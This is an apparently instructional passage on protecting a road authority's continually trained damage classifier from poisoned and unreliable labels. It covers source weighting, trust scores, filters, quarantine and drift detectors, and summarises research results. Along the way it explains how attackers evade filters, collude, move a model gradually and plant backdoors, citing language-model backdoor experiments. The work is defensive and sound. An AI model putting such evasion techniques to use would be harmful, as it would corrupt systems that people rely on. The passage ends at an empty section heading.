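A large neural network would spoil this test because it could memorise both sets of photos and produce a discrepancy close to 1 for any source, honest or not. Konstantinov and Lampert used linear classifiers, which work on a short list of features that another program has already extracted from each image or text, and the authority should do the same.

The next step is to choose a weight αᵢ for each source. The weights can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and they should minimise

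Σ αᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The first term is the average discrepancy of the data in use, so it favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second measures how much the result depends on chance, and it is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to its number of records. The setting λ decides how much this second term counts. At λ = 0, the source closest to the reference set gets all the weight. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary training on all the data. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training with part of the reference set held back and testing on that part.

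The operator then multiplies each source's average loss by its weight and trains the model as usual. FLTrust, a federated learning method, also uses trusted data for scoring, but it scores model updates instead of records.

#### The weights for the road authority

Suppose the authority finds discrepancies of 0 for the inspectors, 0.05 for the contractors and 0.20 for the app, and sets λ = 1. The solution has a cut-off, v. A source with a discrepancy above v gets nothing, and every other source gets a weight proportional to mᵢ(v − dᵢ). If only the inspectors and contractors are below the cut-off, v satisfies

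200v² + 5,000(v − 0.05)² = 1

which gives v = 0.0581. The two sources' weights are then proportional to 200 × 0.0581 = 11.6 and 5,000 × 0.0081 = 40.3. Dividing by their sum gives 0.22 for the inspectors and 0.78 for the contractors. The app's discrepancy is far above the cut-off, so its weight is 0.

| Choice of weights | Discrepancy term | Chance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
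| Contractors only | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Every label counts equally | 0.186 | 0.004 | 0.190 |
| 0.22, 0.78 and 0 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.058 |

The app, the largest source, gets no weight because its size can only reduce the chance term, which is already down to 0.019. Each unit of weight given to the app would add 0.20 to the discrepancy term. Even five million app labels would get no weight if their discrepancy were the same. Among the remaining labels, one from an inspector counts about seven times as much as one from a contractor.

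These weights are less certain than they look. The inspectors' discrepancy is zero because their labels are the reference set, so it doesn't show that they are honest. The contractors' 0.05 may be partly chance. If a single model has a true error rate of 10%, the rate measured on 200 photos is typically off by about two percentage points, and the maximum over many models varies more. Ten weeks of inspector labels would reduce this error considerably. The app's 0.20 may also have an innocent cause, since its users mostly photograph damaged roads. The authority could compare app photos with inspector photos of the same kind of road before it rejects the whole source.

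The choice of λ matters too. Below about 0.7, the inspectors get all the weight, while the app gets none until λ reaches about 11. Konstantinov and Lampert derived the formula from a proved limit on the trained model's expected loss. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, that loss exceeds the lowest possible in the model class by at most

2Σ αᵢdᵢ + 6√(ln(4/δ)/2) × √(Σ αᵢ²/mᵢ) + a term for the flexibility of the model class

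At 95% confidence, this corresponds to λ = 4.4, which would give the inspectors 7% and the contractors 93%. Even then, the first two terms add up to 0.22. The limit is therefore useful for deriving a rule but too loose to guarantee a good road classifier. It also uses the true discrepancies, which the authority can only estimate.

A source's average can also hide a targeted attack. If one firm falsifies 50 labels on its own repair patches, it affects only 1% of the contractors' 5,000 labels and can change their discrepancy by at most 0.01. Rating each firm separately raises that limit to 0.10, because the 50 labels are a tenth of the firm's 500. The contractors' large weight also makes them a more rewarding target for an attacker.

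#### How the method performed

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products. For each product, they trained a model to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 100 verified reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each other product. The average error was 28.9% with their weights, 30.1% with the verified reviews alone and 31.2% with all reviews merged. The gain is small but clear, since the standard errors were about 0.2 points.

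The second test used animal photographs, split into one clean group and 59 outside sources, each with 500 images. The classifiers had to recognise 85 attributes, such as whether an animal was black. Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted up to 59 of the sources in six ways, including shuffled labels and blurred images, which gave 510 combinations of attribute and corruption. They counted a difference as significant only if it exceeded the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

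With ten corrupted sources, the weights did significantly better than merging everything in 115 combinations and about equally well in the other 395. With 50 corrupted sources, they did better than merging everything in 468 combinations and better than the clean group alone in 442. When every outside source was corrupted, the method did about as well as the clean group alone. It tolerated a corrupt majority because it compared each source with verified data, whereas methods that took a median across sources failed once most of them were bad. However, none of the corruptions came from an attacker trying to keep the discrepancy low.

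For contractors who can't hand over their photos, Konstantinov and Lampert suggest sending each one the reference set so that it can calculate its own discrepancy, in secure hardware if necessary. This protects the contractors' data, but a dishonest contractor could study the reference set and learn which false labels would escape the comparison.

### What is gained by knowing where each record came from

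Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022), in *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, show what a source label adds with an example of ten equally large sources, where half the records from one source are wrong and all the records from the other nine are correct. Any record has a 5% chance of being wrong if its source is unknown, but with the label, the chance is 50% for records from the bad source and zero for the rest.

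In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) ask how much extra data can make up for not knowing which source each piece of data came from. They study a yes-or-no question where the learner knows how reliable each type of source is. If no source misleads on average, and the average source is a distance q from being useless, a learner who can't see the sources needs at most a constant multiple of 1/q times as much data as one who can.

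For example, suppose 1% of labellers always know whether a road is damaged and the rest toss a coin. Someone who knows which labellers are experts needs about 230 labels to be right 95% of the time, since one expert label is enough. Someone who sees only the labels needs about 27,000, because on average only 50.5% of them are correct. If half the labellers always tell the truth and the other half always lie, the labels cancel out, and more data doesn't help someone who doesn't know who sent each label.

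An operator doesn't usually know in advance who is lying, but grouping the records by source still helps. If an attacker can alter a share ε of the records in one merged dataset, then on some problems no method can get the error below 2ε more than half the time, however much data it has. For the app group's 4.5% of the labels, that limit would be 9%. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, showed that when the records are grouped by source and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources, the error can approach the best possible as each source supplies more data.

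Their method needs no reference set. It measures the discrepancy between every pair of sources and keeps a source only if it is close to at least half of the others. Because most sources are honest, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, so training on its data does limited harm. If β is the share of dishonest sources, k the number of honest ones and m the number of records from each, the extra error shrinks in proportion to

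1/√(km) + β/√m

leaving out constants and logarithms. With nine honest contracting firms, one dishonest firm and 500 photos from each, this is 0.015 + 0.004 = 0.019. One honest firm on its own would give 1/√500 = 0.045, so the honest firms gain from pooling their data even with a dishonest firm among them. But with the constants restored, the limit is at least 0.28 at 95% confidence, before the terms for the model's flexibility. At this scale, the theory supports grouping records by firm but doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier.

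Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that merging the sources first loses this advantage, even if the operator uses a robust training method. Adding sources isn't enough either, because each source has to supply more records if the dishonest share stays the same. This is a problem for the app, where an account might send five reports a week.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, found a similar pattern in the simpler task of estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs, such as each type of road damage. Honest sources with m records each vary by about 1/√m through chance. A dishonest source has to stay within roughly that range to pass as honest, so a share β of such sources can shift the estimate by only about β/√m. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends this approach to yes-or-no classification.

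But honest sources can differ for good reasons. Qiao and Valiant show that if their true frequencies differ from the target by up to η, no method can guarantee an error below 2η + β/√(2m) more than half the time. With one dishonest firm in ten (β = 0.1) and 500 photos from each firm (m = 500), the second term is only 0.003. If the honest firms differ by up to 0.05 because they work on different roads (η = 0.05), the first term is 0.10. The authority would therefore gain more by comparing firms on roads that several of them have photographed than by collecting more photos of unrelated roads.

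### Rating sources without a reference set

If several people label the same photo, the operator can estimate their reliability from how often their labels agree. Dawid and Skene set out the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The method starts with a guess at each correct answer, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each person's error rates from those guesses, uses the error rates to calculate new probabilities for the answers, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

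Suppose this gives one labeller an accuracy of 90% and two others 70%. The first calls a road damaged and the others call it sound. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of damage are (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7)² = 1.65, a probability of 62%. The more reliable labeller outweighs the other two, whereas a majority vote would have called the road sound. The calculation assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. It also needs different people to label the same stretches of road, so the authority would have to group app reports by stretch.

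Truth discovery applies the same reasoning to conflicting claims from websites, databases or sensors. It gives more weight to sources that agree with the likely answers, and treats an answer as more likely when highly weighted sources support it. *DataRecycle* (2026) lists other evidence these systems use, including how sources interact, how their claims spread and whether their links to one another look unusual.

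Once the operator has a reliability score for a source, they can use it to lower the source's confidence without reversing its answer. Cherifi and Szafrański (2017), in *An Incremental Evidential Conflict Resolution Method for Data stream Fusion In IoT*, use a standard rule that multiplies a source's support for each answer by the source's reliability and assigns the remainder to "don't know". If a camera gives "damaged" 0.8 and "sound" 0.2, and its reliability is 0.6, the result is 0.48 for "damaged", 0.12 for "sound" and 0.40 for "don't know". Their full method updates reliability as data arrives, without storing the whole stream, but they tested it only on synthetic data.

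#### Rating sources by the model's losses

Capstick and colleagues rate sources during training, without needing overlapping labels. Neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorise mistakes, so records from an unreliable source tend to have higher losses early in training. Their method, Loss Adapted Plasticity (LAP), uses this difference.

For each source, LAP keeps the last 25 average losses and a counter C that starts at zero. If the source's mean loss is more than 0.8 standard deviations above the weighted mean of the other sources, C rises by one. Otherwise it falls by one, but never below zero. LAP multiplies the source's gradients by 1 − tanh²(0.005C), where tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as C grows. The multiplier is 0.79 at C = 100, 0.42 at 200 and 0.07 at 400, so a bad source contributes early on and then loses its influence.

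The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The bad sources were wholly corrupted.

| Test | Bad sources | Ordinary training | LAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, clean | 0 of 10 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 4 of 10 | 57.5 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one label for each whole batch | 4 of 10 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, random labels | 6 of 10 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
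| IMDB film reviews, random labels | 4 of 10 | 65.0 | 72.0 |

LAP barely reduced accuracy on clean data and recovered much of the accuracy lost to bad data. It helped with the clothing pictures even though most sources were bad, probably because random errors don't form a pattern that the network can learn early. An organised group that applied one consistent false rule would be much more likely to defeat it. The clothing results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.8 points for ordinary training and 3.4 for LAP.

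When the operator has little evidence, estimated weights can do worse than equal weights. *Extreme Volatility Warning under Label Scarcity via Multi-Source Anomaly Fusion* (2026) compared ways of combining three sources to predict financial turbulence from few labelled examples. Equal weights had a 0.680 chance of ranking a turbulent period above a calm one, compared with 0.608 to 0.668 for rules that learned the weights. Equal weighting fell slightly behind some other simple rules on a second measure, but it is a sensible starting point for firms about which the authority knows equally little.

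### Updating trust over time

One week's results can mislead, because a reliable source sometimes makes mistakes and an unreliable one is sometimes right by luck. *Source Reliability Weighted Observer Design for Open Client Server Networks* (2026) deals with this by scoring each sensor every time it appears and averaging the scores. But a plain average changes more slowly as scores accumulate. A contractor with 100 perfect weeks could send nothing but false labels for another 100 weeks before its average fell to one half.

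A forgetting factor makes old behaviour count for less:

new trust = g × old trust + (1 − g) × latest score

The latest score could be the share of the source's checked labels that were right, and g is a number between 0 and 1. Trust in the contractor falls from 1 to below one half after seven bad weeks if g = 0.9, or after two if g = 0.5.

Faster forgetting also makes honest sources look erratic. If the authority checks five labels a week from a source that is right 90% of the time, a factor of 0.5 puts the source's trust below 0.8 in about one week out of eight, while a factor of 0.9 almost never does. The authority should update trust when it has checked a new batch, instead of every Friday, so that a vehicle stuck in snow for three weeks doesn't lose trust for sending nothing.

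### How trust scores fail

#### Good behaviour before an attack

The contractor with 100 perfect weeks begins its attack with full trust. At 500 false labels a week and g = 0.9, it can send 3,500 before its trust drops below one half, and together they have as much influence as about 2,600 fully trusted labels. The authority can let trust fall quickly and recover slowly, for example with g = 0.5 after a poor score and 0.95 after a good one. That shortens the attack and makes trust harder to regain, but it also penalizes honest contractors for unlucky samples.

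Even this helps only if the score falls. If a firm mislabels 50 of its 500 photos, all 50 showing its own patches, and labels the rest correctly, it still scores 90%. As with contamination rates, the authority needs a separate score for each kind of photo that a firm could gain from falsifying, and it should check those photos more often.

#### False identities and collusion

Someone who can open accounts freely can abandon one with a bad reputation and start again, or create enough accounts to form a majority. The guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues requires most sources to be honest, so it fails in the second case. Accounts that have supplied only a few labels are also hard to rate. If 500 accounts each choose five yes-or-no labels by coin toss, about 16 will get all five right, and an operator that promotes accounts with perfect records would promote them.

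New accounts should start with little trust, and the operator should limit the combined influence of groups that are hard to fake, such as accounts with verified addresses in one district. Under the discrepancy formula, splitting the same records among many accounts with equal discrepancies leaves their combined weight unchanged, but an attacker can still gain influence by sending more records that match the reference set.

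Rating labellers by how often they agree assumes that they work independently, so collusion can distort the ratings. Suppose five accounts label the same 100 photos, and a haulage firm runs three of them. If those three always give the same answer, they win every majority vote, and Dawid and Skene's method starts by rating them 100% accurate. The two honest labellers appear wrong whenever they disagree with the firm. Repeating the calculation reinforces the mistake. To correct it, the authority needs verified labels or evidence that the accounts are linked.

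#### Honest minorities

Suppose residents of a district with brick-paved streets correctly label them "sound", but the model gives each photo a 90% probability of damage. Their labels have a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 for labels that agree with the model. A method such as LAP would gradually reduce the residents' influence, so the model would learn less about brick and their losses would stay high. Capstick and colleagues warn that any method for noisy data can create this kind of bias against minority groups. LAP assumes that all accurate records come from the same distribution, but this district's records come from a different one.

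Peng and colleagues' smart-home system has a similar weakness. It predicts each sensor's reading from the other sensors, gives a low trust score to readings far from the prediction, and updates itself only on the more trusted half of each batch. This keeps out many faulty readings, but it can also exclude the first accurate readings after a real change.

Before lowering the trust of an unusual source, the authority should have inspectors check a random sample of that source's own photos. Suppose honest users are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. If the authority checks 20 photos and accepts a source with at least 15 correct labels, it will wrongly reject about 1% of honest sources and accept about 2% of unreliable ones. Checking ten sources a week this way would use all 200 of the inspectors' labels.

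## Screen new records before training on them

A trust level applies to everything a source sends, but good contractors mislabel some photos and unreliable app users label many correctly. Record-level filters check each labeled photo individually. Most compare a record with data the operator already has and reject it if it differs too much.

### What each filter rejects

The filters work on features, the numbers that a program extracts from each photo.

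| Filter | Rejects a record if | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | Its feature values are too large overall | False labels on ordinary photos |
| Distance from class centre | It is too far from the average record with the same label | Many false records just inside the limit |
| Slab | It is too far from that average along the line between the two class centres | Changes to features that don't separate the classes |
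| Loss | The current model gives its label too low a probability | False labels on photos the model is unsure about |
| Nearest neighbours | It has no close neighbours, or they carry a different label | A cluster of false records that support one another |
| Reject on negative impact | Adding it to a small training set causes more errors | Records that do harm only together, or only on photos outside the test |

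Suppose each photo has two features, a crack score and a shadow score. The average "damaged" photo is at (3, 1) and the average "sound" photo is at (1, 1). Someone labels a photo of a cracked road at (3, 1) "sound", which puts it at a distance of 2 from the "sound" average. A correctly labelled photo of a sound road under trees, at (1, 4), is at a distance of 3. Any distance limit that rejects the mislabelled photo therefore also rejects the correctly labelled one.

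The slab filter scores a record by taking the dot product of its difference from its class's centre and the difference between the two centres, (2, 0). The record with the false label scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4 and the honest one scores 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0, so the filter can separate them. But it would miss a backdoor's yellow paint mark, because such marks are equally rare in both classes.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested the centre, slab, loss and neighbour filters, and a fifth that rejects records with unusual combinations of features. The filters stopped older attacks, which were designed without filters in mind, but three new attacks got past them. Adding 3% poisoned records raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

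The attacks placed many poisoned records close together. If a filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, six nearly identical false photos all look normal because each has the other five close by. For common two-class linear classifiers, Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker needs only two distinct records, repeated many times. The road authority should therefore delete near-duplicates first, although an attacker can get around this by photographing the same crack from several angles. Comparing labels between neighbours doesn't solve the problem either, because the contractor that supplies 83% of the labels on its own patches also supplies most of their neighbours.

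Their attacker had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the test data and the training method. The filters also took their class centres and other settings from data that already contained the poison. An operator can avoid this weakness by calculating these settings from its reference set.

#### Training with and without a record

Reject on negative impact, or RONI, measures how much a record harms the model instead of how unusual the record looks. In the spam experiments, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the filter's existing mail, and repeated the draw five times. They trained the filter with and without each new message and compared the errors. Adding any message from the attack that filled spam with ordinary words made the filter classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly, on average. Adding a harmless spam message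 made it classify at most 4.4 fewer correctly. A cut-off between those figures caught every attack message and flagged none of the 120 harmless ones.

The training sets were small enough for a single message to have a visible effect. Testing the app's 50,000 weekly photos with five draws each would take about 250,000 small training runs, which is practical only with a very simple classifier. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, lists RONI among defences that need no verified data. The authority should still test on its reference set, because poison in the test data would distort the comparison.

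RONI failed against the narrower attack meant to block one future email, because the test messages didn't include that email. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a version that measures a record's effect only on chosen targets, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) objects that the defender must know the targets in advance. The road authority knows some of them from its threat model, so it could test each contractor's photos on verified pictures of that contractor's patches. This test would still miss records that each do little harm but together do a lot.

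### Four defences in online learning

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines when a filter makes an attack impossible and when it barely slows one down. Its main analysis uses the semi-online setting described earlier, except that the attacker adds up to K records anywhere in the stream instead of altering existing ones. The attacker tries to move a linear classifier's parameters to a chosen target, such as the reverse of the correct ones.

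Each record labelled "damaged" moves such a classifier towards the record's features, and each one labelled "sound" moves it away from them. The attack therefore depends on whether the filter accepts any record that moves the classifier towards the target.

Suppose the classifier uses one feature, a crack score, shifted so that the average photo scores 0, damaged roads average +1 and sound roads average −1. A filter with a limit of 0.8 accepts "damaged" labels on scores from 0.2 to 1.8 and "sound" labels on scores from −1.8 to −0.2. Every accepted record increases the classifier's parameter, so no number of them can reverse the classifier. If the limit is 1.2, the filter also accepts a "damaged" label on a score of −0.2. That record lowers the parameter, and enough copies of it will reverse the classifier.

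Wang and colleagues proved conditions of this kind for four defences. The second is a labelling oracle, a trusted person or program that labels whatever photos the attacker submits.

| Defence | When rapid poisoning is possible | When no attack can reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on feature size | Always | Never |
| Labelling oracle | Some correctly labelled records push straight towards the target, including ones very close to the average photo | All correctly labelled records lie in a convex region, one without dents or holes, that misses the target's direction |
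| Distance from class centre | The limit is wide enough to accept the average photo under either label | Average honest records push away from the target, and the limit excludes any that push towards it |
| Slab | The accepted band for either label includes the average photo | Neither band includes it, and honest records push away from the target along the line between the centres |

"Rapid" means that the number of poisoned records needed grows only with log(λ/ε), where λ is the size of the target parameters and ε is how far from them the attacker will accept ending up. Getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra records. A defence that makes the target unreachable may still let the attacker do some damage by moving the model towards it. The result for the labelling oracle is a concern for the authority, because an attacker can move a model with correctly labelled photos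 by choosing which ones to send.

The experiments used tumour data, film reviews, handwritten digits and clothing pictures. The attackers added 80 to 200 records at the end of the stream to try to reverse the classifier. The limit on feature size gave the least protection. The slab filter could make reversal impossible while keeping 70% to 80% of honest records.

#### Why the learning problem matters

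A more realistic attacker can't see future records, controls only certain positions in the stream and tries to cause errors throughout it. Wang and colleagues compared two extreme cases, both with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones and only a limit on feature size.

In the easy case, the single feature is +1 or −1, and its sign gives the answer. Each clean record contains all the information needed to learn this rule, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean records.

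In the hard case, there are 10,000 features and each clean record contains only one of them. The attacker can put 1,000 features into one record, each with a value of 0.032, without exceeding the size limit. When the parameters are near zero and the learning rate is 1, a clean record moves one parameter by about 0.5, so the ten clean records produce a total movement of about 5. The poisoned record moves 1,000 parameters by about 0.016 each, for a total of about 16. This attacker can, with more than 99% probability, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean records.

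Tests with 10% poison showed a similar pattern. Error rates were lowest on the tumour data, which has nine features, and highest on the film reviews. With weak filters, the attacker caused more errors on the reviews than the number of poisoned records it sent. The slab filter did best on every dataset, and most filters worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of the stream. If the authority relies mainly on a strict filter, it should therefore expect to lose a lot of honest data. A filter that keeps 90% of the stream would discard about 5,000 app photos a week.

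Wang and colleagues built their filters from clean data, and the older clustering attack did poorly in their tests because it ignored the order of the stream. This may be why the slab filter's success seems to conflict with Koh and colleagues' results. The comparison supports calculating class centres from inspectors' labels. It doesn't show that the filter works for neural networks or against targeted attacks or backdoors, which Wang and colleagues left to future work.

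### Why random mistakes are easier to handle

Random mistakes partly cancel out, but an attacker can put every false label on one kind of photo, as with the concrete joints. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, whereas an attacker can coordinate all the false records.

An operator can even correct for some random mistakes without finding them. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Learning for Weakly Labeled Streams*, use a noise transition matrix, a table of how often each true label becomes each observed label. If labellers flip 20% of labels in both directions, the corrected loss is:

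(0.8 × loss on the observed label − 0.2 × loss on the other label) / 0.6

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label. The correction makes individual updates less stable, and the proven limit on the total extra loss grows with the largest entry in the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities. That entry is 1.33 when labellers flip 20% of labels and 5.5 when they flip 45%.

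The method estimates the flip rates from anchor points, which are records whose true class is certain, such as a photo of a deep pothole. It assumes the rates depend only on the class. If the week's only false labels are the 500 that one contractor gave its own patches, the average flip rate is 0.9%, so the correction has little effect.

### Methods for streams with wrong labels

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) found that wrong labels in a replay buffer speed up forgetting. In its method, new records first wait in a temporary buffer, where a neural network learns to compare the images without using their labels. The program then gives an image a higher score if it resembles many others with the same label, especially typical ones. It converts the scores into probabilities that the labels are right, keeps the records that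 are probably correct in a purified buffer, and trains the final classifier on that buffer.

The method assumes that correct records form the largest cluster under each label. It could therefore discard correctly labelled "sound" photos from a district with brick streets, because most photos in that class show asphalt. An attacker who supplied most of the records in a rare class could also form the largest cluster.

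PuriDivER, which Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, introduced, tries to keep stored examples both correct and varied. Low-loss examples are more likely to have correct labels, but they are often similar to what the model already knows. When the buffer is full, PuriDivER deletes the example with the highest value of

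(1 − α) × loss + α × average similarity to stored examples with the same label

It keeps α at or below 0.5. Wrong labels often look like useful variety. In a test with 40% random errors, accuracy fell from 57% to 30% when α rose from 0.5 to 0.6.

PuriDivER then splits the buffer into three groups. It trains normally on examples that look correct, adjusts doubtful labels where the model is confident, and learns from the remaining images without their labels. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of small photographs with that of the best of twelve combinations of earlier methods. One-way errors mostly relabel examples of each affected class as one particular other class.

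| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, best earlier | PuriDivER | CIFAR-100, best earlier | PuriDivER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random | 61.3 | 61.3 | 32.1 | 35.6 |
| 40% random | 50.9 | 59.2 | 23.9 | 33.4 |
| 60% random | 35.1 | 52.4 | 14.8 | 28.8 |
| 20% one-way | 60.6 | 61.6 | 32.4 | 34.6 |
| 40% one-way | 46.9 | 47.1 | 21.6 | 25.7 |

The large gains on random errors shrink when the errors follow a pattern, even one not designed to defeat the method. With 40% one-way errors on CIFAR-10, the difference is well within the variation between runs.

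Newer methods change when and how the program checks labels. *ErrorEraser* (2025) learns which regions of the data are common, uses them to find labels that are probably wrong, and adjusts the model to remove what the model learned from those labels. *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback* (2025) sorts new records into "clean" and "noisy" waiting areas. When a waiting area fills up, a newer version of the sorting model scores its records again, and those with consistent scores move into the matching replay buffer.

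*Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses evidence from neighbouring examples to choose what to replay. It argues that when the loss on an old example rises, the model may be forgetting something useful or unlearning a wrong label. Its method, SPHERE, improved three replay methods on two image datasets with moderate or high random label noise. With cleaner labels, the benefit depended on the replay method. These techniques could help the authority with careless app users, but success against random noise is weak evidence that they would protect against an attacker.

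### What a 95% filter leaves behind

Suppose 1,000 of the app's 50,000 weekly records are poisoned. A filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of honest records.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 980 | 48,020 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,930 | 48,070 | 50,000 |

The filter reduces the poisoned share from 2% to 0.1%, but just over half of the records it flags are honest. If only 100 records were poisoned, it would flag 95 of them and 998 honest ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged records would be poisoned.

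If the authority discards everything flagged, it loses only 2% of its honest app data. This does little harm if the wrongly flagged records are random, but if they come mainly from brick streets, the model may lose nearly all its examples of brick. The 50 poisoned records accepted each week may also matter, because they would add up to 250 in five weeks, which was enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language-model experiments.

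The 95% figure also applies only to the attack used to measure it. An attacker who knows the filter can choose records like those it missed, so the authority needs to test the filter against attacks designed to get past it.

### Quarantine and human review

The authority can quarantine a doubtful record, storing it and deciding later whether to accept or delete it. The delay is useful only if new evidence arrives in the meantime. Another user may photograph the same crack, a repair crew may report what it found, or staff may discover a group of false accounts and delete all their quarantined records.

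Automatic malware labels can change as more is learned about a program, so *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) keeps potentially unreliable samples out of the replay buffer for a fixed time so that their labels can settle. An analyst also labels the new samples that differ most from what the model has learned. On one set of Windows malware, SEED scored 0.810 out of 1 for detecting later malware over seven months, compared with 0.613 for an older method that also had only some of the labels. This comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the delay helped.

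A four-week quarantine for all app records would hold 200,000 photos at a time. If the authority tightened its definition of damage in June, app labels that used the new definition would not reach the model until July. Inspectors' labels should skip quarantine so that the model still gets some current data every week. Contractors' photos that have already waited three weeks at the depot may need a shorter hold than app photos.

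#### Spending a small labelling budget

Human review is slow. Amalapuram and colleagues cite a rate of about 80 samples a day for one malware analyst, who would need 24 working days to review 1,930 flagged records. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) reports a similar problem with text. Filters helped reviewers find some poisoned examples easily, but the reviewers had to inspect large parts of the training data to find most of them.

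Grouping flags by account can greatly reduce this work. Suppose the 1,000 poisoned records come from 200 accounts with five records each, and honest users also send five each. If the filter's mistakes are independent, nearly all 200 bad accounts will have at least two flagged records, but only about 38 of the 9,800 honest accounts will. The authority could check one flagged photo from each of these 238 accounts instead of all 1,930 flagged photos. If the photo's label is false, the authority can quarantine the account's other records, including those the filter missed.

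That is still slightly more than the inspectors' 200 weekly labels, so some accounts would have to wait. The calculation would also fail if the attacker sent one record from each of 1,000 accounts, or if the filter's mistakes all affected the same honest users. A single wrong label is a good reason to quarantine an account's records, even though it is weak evidence that the owner is dishonest.

The inspectors should save some checks for accepted records, especially photos of surfaces that somebody could profit from mislabelling. If 50 of 48,070 records were poisoned, the inspectors would need to check about 2,900 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Twenty checks on one contractor's patches would be much more useful, because if half the labels on those patches were false, the inspectors would almost certainly find some.

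### When the model chooses its own training data

A loss filter uses the model's predictions to select which labels can change the model, so it can keep out labels that would correct the model, as LAP could with the brick streets. Methods that let a model label new data for itself carry a similar risk, because the model trains on its own mistakes. Amalapuram and colleagues call this self-poisoning.

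An attacker can also get past the filter by moving the model gradually. Suppose the filter accepts a "sound" label only if the current model gives the photo at most an 80% probability of damage. It would reject a false label on a photo the model puts at 88%, so the attacker starts with photos at about 79%. With a learning rate of 0.1, each false "sound" label lowers the road classifier's constant term by about 0.08. After eight such labels, with no honest updates in between, the photo that started at 88% is just under 80%, and the filter accepts a false label on it. The attacker can then move on to clearer cases of damage.

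If the authority screens a contractor's records with a model trained partly on that contractor's earlier photos, past false labels can make new ones look normal. It can avoid this by scoring new records with a separate model updated only with verified labels. It should keep that model fixed while screening each batch, so that accepting one record doesn't make the next one easier to accept.

A fixed filter becomes outdated, however. When a new road surface appears, even a filter built entirely from clean data may reject every correct label for it. The authority should have inspectors check a random sample of each week's rejected photos, add the verified ones to the reference set, and rebuild the filter.

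## Tell a real change in the world from an attack

Real drift and poisoning can both produce labels that contradict the old ones. A model has to learn from some of these labels to stay up to date, but if it accepts all of them, anyone who sends enough can steer its predictions. Filters and trust scores don't reliably separate drift from poisoning, because most of them rely on assumptions based on older data, which may no longer hold.

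### How drift detectors raise an alarm

A drift detector runs alongside the model and tracks one statistic, usually the share of new labels that contradict the model's answers. The Drift Detection Method (DDM, 2004) calculates the error rate p over the n records since its last reset, and the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It warns when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min.

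After the warning, the system usually collects new records in a buffer and trains a second model on them, then replaces the first model with the second at the drift signal (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020, *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*).

An attacker can exploit this with few labels. Suppose 250 of the last 2,500 app labels contradicted the road classifier, so that p is 0.10 and s is 0.006. The warning level is then 0.112 and the drift level 0.118. If a group sends only contradicting labels at a quiet hour, the 17th triggers the warning and the 34th triggers the drift signal, so seven accounts with five reports each are enough. Every label in the buffer would be false, and the replacement model would be trained only on those labels. A longer buffer would dilute the false labels, but the authority would still have replaced a good model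 for no reason.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and compares older and newer parts of it. If their averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. For parts with n₀ and n₁ records, n in total, the threshold is

√((1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)/2)

where δ controls how often false alarms occur. With δ = 0.002 and two weeks of 50,000 app labels each, the threshold is about 2 percentage points. A rise of one point a week stays below it at first, but triggers an alarm by the end of the fourth week, when the last two weeks average two points more than the first two. The alarm gives no clue to the cause. Once ADWIN has dropped the older data, the new level also becomes its standard for normal, even if an attacker produced it.

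### False alarms and blocked learning

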